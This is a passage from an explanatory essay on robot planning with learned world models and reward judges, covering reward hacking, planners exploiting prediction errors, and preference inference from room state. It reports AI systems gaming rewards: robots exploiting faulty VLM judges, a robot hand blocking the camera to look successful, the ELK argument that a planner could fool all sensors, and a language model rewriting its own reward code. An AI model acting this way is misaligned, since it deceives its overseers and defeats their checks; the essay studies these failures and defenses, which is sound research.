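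Larger models make such mistakes too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks with rewards from various models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The robots quickly found behaviour that these models wrongly rewarded as success. The researchers then trained a smaller model on videos that included failures and reversed progress. Robots learned 24 of the tasks from its rewards, but fewer than ten from those of any other model tested.

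Models trained to judge robots can also reward the wrong behavior. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, one such model, frequently gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot was handling the wrong object.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added errors to a detector that determines when a robot moves on to its next command, and measured the effect on performance. Errors in 10% of cases did no damage. At 30% and 50%, false positives sharply lowered performance, probably because the robot abandoned commands before finishing them. Missed successes did less harm, but the errors in this test were independent, so a success missed at one check could soon be detected at another. A real detector may miss the same success repeatedly.

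Reward hacking does not always occur. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports that the true reward rose along with the VLM's reward throughout training. With longer training, the agent might still have learned to exploit errors in the VLM's reward.

A stricter judge helps. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues have a second VLM rewrite the judge's instruction. They keep a new version only if it improves the judge's verdicts on three to ten demonstrations, and they give correctly rejected failures 100 times the weight of correctly recognised successes. This weighting can produce an instruction that leads the judge never to grant a reward, so they repeat the process from several starting points. The rewritten instructions led to better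 policies in simulation and worked on a real arm. However, the failures used to evaluate the instructions are only unfinished stages of successful demonstrations, so the judge could still accept a different kind of failure, such as a mug on the shelf with the vase in pieces below it.

### When the imagined result is wrong

A planner can choose a bad plan even when its score is accurate for real outcomes, because it applies the score to predicted outcomes, and the predictions may be wrong. To separate errors in the score from errors in the predictions, one can carry out the plans and apply the same score to the real outcomes.

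Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, did this with DINO-WM on 112 short tasks for a simulated arm. When they scored the real outcomes, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time. When they scored the predictions, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 tasks, and in all of them its real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

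A larger search did not solve the problem. With four times as many candidates, the predicted cost fell on 108 of the 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes dropped from 45 to 43. Those of a related model, JEPA-WM, rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

More search can also lower the success rate. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran DINO-WM in an environment where the agent has to get past a wall. Success peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of CEM and fell to 35.6% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. A planner that relies only on this cost therefore cannot detect when to stop.

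Replanning can hide these errors. In Zhang and Li (2026), *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, the final candidates of a small search in a maze included at least one successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2%. With replanning, the agent still reached the goal in 89.6% of episodes, because it could correct a bad choice after a few steps. Replanning can't undo irreversible damage, such as a robot breaking a vase.

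Zhang and Li also measured how much of the error in choosing candidates came from the predictions. They scored the choices on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing at random. In the maze, JEPA-WM's choices scored 0.61 with predicted outcomes and 0.06 with real ones, so nearly all the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, the scores were 0.58 and 0.53. A perfect world model would hardly have helped, because latent distance was a poor guide to which of the final candidates would succeed.

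Many failures have causes other than overrated plans. In 17 of the 20 Push-T failures that Jia and colleagues examined during development, a known solution scored better than every recorded candidate, so the search had missed it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five.

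### Averages that hide a risk

Even a prediction that is right on average can mislead. World models trained to minimise squared error predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose one latent number is 0 if the vase is standing and 1 if it is broken, and a shortcut breaks the vase 10% of the time. The model predicts 0.1, so the planner computes a cost of

0.1² = 0.01

But the true cost is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, so the expected cost is 0.1. If a safe detour leaves the arm slightly out of place, at a cost of 0.05, the planner takes the shortcut even though the shortcut's true expected cost is twice as high.

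*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) illustrates this problem with an agent crossing ice, where a fallen agent near the goal can score better than a safe one taking a detour. Its planner, CoLaP, scores each plan by the expected time to reach the goal and learns from reward-free data which outcomes are irreversible. CoLaP had the highest average success rate on nine tasks where such accidents could happen. The data presumably has to include some accidents, so a robot would already need to have broken something.

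### Penalising uncertainty

Plan2Explore heads for situations where its predictors disagree. A cautious planner can do the opposite and add a penalty for disagreement:

Cost = distance to the goal + β · disagreement

Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested this on LeWorldModel, using random variations of one predictor in place of an ensemble. With a well-chosen β, success rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three tasks. Strong penalties lowered success by 4.7 to 13.4 points in the two-room environment. Strongly rewarding disagreement, as an explorer would, lowered success on all four tasks.

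The gains may be small because disagreement reveals only some errors. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three DINO-WM predictors on Push-T and then made the simulated floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement between the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. The predictors made almost no use of how the block had moved in earlier frames, so none of them could detect that it was now sliding. More predictors of the same kind would not help, because they would also make almost no use of that motion.

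*Biased Dreams* (2026) finds that rollouts from recurrent world models, the type Dreamer uses, can drift towards familiar latent states. Disagreement can then shrink while the imagined future moves further from the real one.

### Staying near known data

A planner can also avoid strange plans by starting from actions that somebody has already carried out. Jia and colleagues found recorded action sequences whose start and end positions matched the current task and included them in CEM's first batch of candidates. On the 112 arm tasks, this raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88 and JEPA-WM's from 27 to 72.

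They then tried leaving out the world model. On 168 new tasks, executing the average of the 30 nearest recordings succeeded 127 times, compared with at most 87 for letting a world model choose among the same 30 and at most 102 for CEM started from recordings. Averaging beat CEM mostly by putting the hand in the right final position, which the lookup of nearest recordings already took into account. But averaging fails when the recordings take different routes or reach an obstacle at different times. On 64 tasks with a door in a wall, it succeeded three times, compared with 59 for CEM started from recordings.

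These recordings were demonstrations. An agent that has only explored may have recorded nothing close to a solution, and a penalty for leaving familiar states could keep it from ever finding one.

A more direct remedy is to retrain the model on the states where the planner exploits its errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that gradient-based planners drive world models into states that were rare or absent in training. It trains the model on the trajectories that result from such plans. In a simulator this requires only computation, but a robot in a kitchen would have to try out plans that may well be bad and could break things.

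### When the picture is right and the world is not

Even if the world model predicts every camera image perfectly and the score compares images perfectly, the owner's goal photo specifies only what the camera should show. A printed picture of the tidy shelf, held in front of the lens, would match the photo. A household robot is more likely to do something cruder, such as leaving its arm where it hides the broken vase.

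OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from Human Preferences* describes a simulated robot that was learning to grasp an object from people's judgments of short videos. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks whether one could detect such tricks by examining the world model. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A world model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions that lead to footage people would approve of. The argument runs as follows:

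1. Some plans produce reassuring footage although the diamond is gone, for example because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera.
2. To predict footage accurately, the world model may have to keep track of what is really happening. Its latent state would then contain the fact that the diamond is gone.
3. One could train another network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the latent state. People would supply the correct answers in cases they can check.
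4. Two very different reporters would give all of these answers correctly. A "direct translator" reports what the latent state contains. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.
5. The two disagree only when the footage would fool people. The training examples can't include such cases with correct answers, so they do not determine which reporter the training produces.

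As with the rewards that fit the same demonstrations, more examples of the same kind do not settle the matter.

Installing more cameras makes deception harder, and for a kitchen it may well be enough. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable planner could find plans that fool all the sensors together. The planner does not need to intend to deceive, because the search ranks plans by their footage.

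Others object that the direct translator should be easier to learn, since the answer is already in the latent state and simulating a person takes extra work. This may be true of many models. But a model's latent state may represent the world in terms very unlike ours, which would make translation complicated, while predicting human beliefs might be comparatively simple. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. For each training strategy they considered, they described a situation in which it could fail, but they did not show that these situations are common.

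For a small household model, step 2 is also doubtful. If nothing behind the printed picture ever affects a later image, training gives the model no reason to store what is there, and no reporter could recover it. The robot hand shows that agents can learn to look successful on camera without doing the task. But the claim that a world model would represent the truth while its reporter gave the answer people expect is supported only by argument, since the 2021 report contains no experiments.

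### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the wider problem of agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. They use causal diagrams to find ways an action could raise the reward without achieving the task. An agent may change the reward function itself, for example by replacing the owner's goal photo with a picture of the table as it is now. Or it may corrupt the function's input, as with the printed picture.

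For the first kind, they propose that the agent judge every imagined future by its current reward function. A future in which the robot has swapped the photo scores badly, because the mug is still on the table and the original photo shows it on the shelf. The planners described here already work this way, since they compute the score from a stored goal that does not change during the rollout. An agent that learns from the reward it receives does not have this protection.

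With this solution, however, if the robot foresees that a new photo would make it act differently later, it may give higher scores to futures in which nobody can replace the photo. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its present goal will always guide its actions, so the robot neither protects the photo nor changes it.

One proposed defense against corrupted inputs is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that remembers putting a picture in front of the lens would not believe that the mug had moved. But somebody has to identify which part of the latent state represents the mug's real position, which is the problem of the reporter again.

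Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past. An agent that never tampers with its reward in training may therefore never learn to do so. This is a good reason not to assume that every trained policy will seek out its reward signal. The argument applies less to a planner, which searches explicitly for high scores and can choose actions it has never tried if the world model predicts their effects.

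Everitt and colleagues' results are mathematical and depend on their models of the agent. Some evidence of tampering comes from a language model. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In a final test, it rewrote the code that computed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. This shows that tampering can emerge from training, but not how often a robot with a world model would do it.

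### The vase that nobody mentioned

Suppose the owner says only "Put the mug on the shelf", and the shortest route goes through a vase. Knocking over the vase does not lower the robot's score, so the robot may do it even if its predictions and the score are both accurate. The owner did not mention the vase because a person would know to avoid it.

Penalising every change to the room would protect the vase, but it would also discourage the robot from opening a cupboard or wiping up a spill, so the robot needs a way to distinguish the changes that matter.

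*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the room's present state is evidence of what people want, because it partly reflects how they have acted on their wishes. For example, a vase still standing in a busy passage suggests that people have been walking round it.

To use this evidence, the robot considers what people might have done before it arrived. For a possible reward r, the probability of the present state s₀ is

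P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(past | r), summed over every past of T steps that ends in s₀

Each possible past is a sequence of states and actions, and it is more likely if its actions would have given a person more reward under r. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into beliefs about r.

For example, suppose the owner has walked past the vase 100 times. An owner who didn't care about it would knock it over on 2% of passes, and one who cared would knock it over on 0.1%. The chance that it is still standing is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% if the owner doesn't care and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% if the owner does. If both were equally likely beforehand, a robot that finds the vase standing should be 87% confident that the owner cares about it. If the vase had been on a cabinet that nobody goes near, it would still be standing either way, and the robot would learn nothing. In Shah and colleagues' small grid worlds, the robot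 likewise learned to protect a vase only if people would otherwise have been likely to break it.

Their algorithm adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in a tiny world whose rules the robot knows. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction. It trains one network to predict the action that probably led to a state and another to predict the state before it, then uses both to simulate backwards from the present. The method adjusts the reward until behaviour simulated forwards from those earlier states resembles the inferred past. Given one state from a simulated body performing a skill such as balancing, it could often reproduce the skill.

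This approach suits an agent that already learns dynamics without rewards, but it is harder to apply in a kitchen because the inference requires a model of what people do, and the robot's recordings show only what its own arm does. The result also depends on T, the length of the past the agent considers. If T is too short, nobody would have had time to break the vase, so the agent can infer little from the vase still standing.

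The state of a room also reflects neglect and lack of time, so the robot might conclude from a dusty shelf that the owner likes dust, or at least does not mind it. A new tenant's kitchen reflects what the previous tenant wanted. The method also can't reveal preferences about situations that have never come up, such as whether the robot may move the vase to another room for an hour.

### Checks before the robot acts

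GenRL lets the owner see the robot's target states as pictures. These can reveal that the robot has chosen the wrong object or shelf, if the decoder draws them clearly enough. They don't show the route unless the robot decodes the whole plan, and they don't guarantee that the plan will work. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the decoded prediction showed the arm opening a door, but in the simulator the door stayed half open. If the robot plans to make the scene look right without completing the task, the decoded target will still look correct.

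The robot can also check its plans against two specifications, such as a goal photo and a sentence, and carry out only a plan that does well on both. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, tested a related idea on LeWorldModel. Their planner compares the predicted latent state with the goal image, and also decodes the prediction into numbers, such as the position of a block, which it compares with a numerical goal. With everything else unchanged, adding the second comparison raised average success over four tasks from 91.0% to 96.5%. Using the numerical goal alone gave 52.0%. The relative weight of the two comparisons matters here too, since weights between those that worked well made the combination worse than the image alone.

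A second score helps more when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the planner averages two equally noisy scores for each of the 1,000 equally good plans. If the errors are independent, the winner's average exceeds its true value by 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the excess is 3.07. Pham and Bera's two scores both start from the same predicted latent state, so a wrong prediction can make both wrong. A photo and a sentence can also miss the same problem if both depend on the same camera or if the owner forgot the vase both times.

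A large difference between the two scores is a reason for the robot to ask its owner. Suppose the plan that best matches the photo takes the mug straight across the table, while the plan that best matches "don't touch the vase" goes around the vase. The robot can show the owner both routes and ask which one is acceptable. If the same plan is good under every plausible reading, as when the exact spot in the photo is free, the robot doesn't need to ask. But it will not ask about a wish that is missing from every reading it considers. The owner may also approve a plan without noticing the problem, especially after answering ten such questions that day.

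Once the robot starts moving, it can compare each prediction with what its camera shows. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the difference between the two doubled on the slippery floor and rose about fivefold when they shoved the block unexpectedly, even though the predictors did not disagree more than usual. A robot that moves slowly and stops when the difference becomes large could abandon many bad plans halfway. The warning comes only after the robot has acted, so it cannot prevent a first movement that knocks the vase over.
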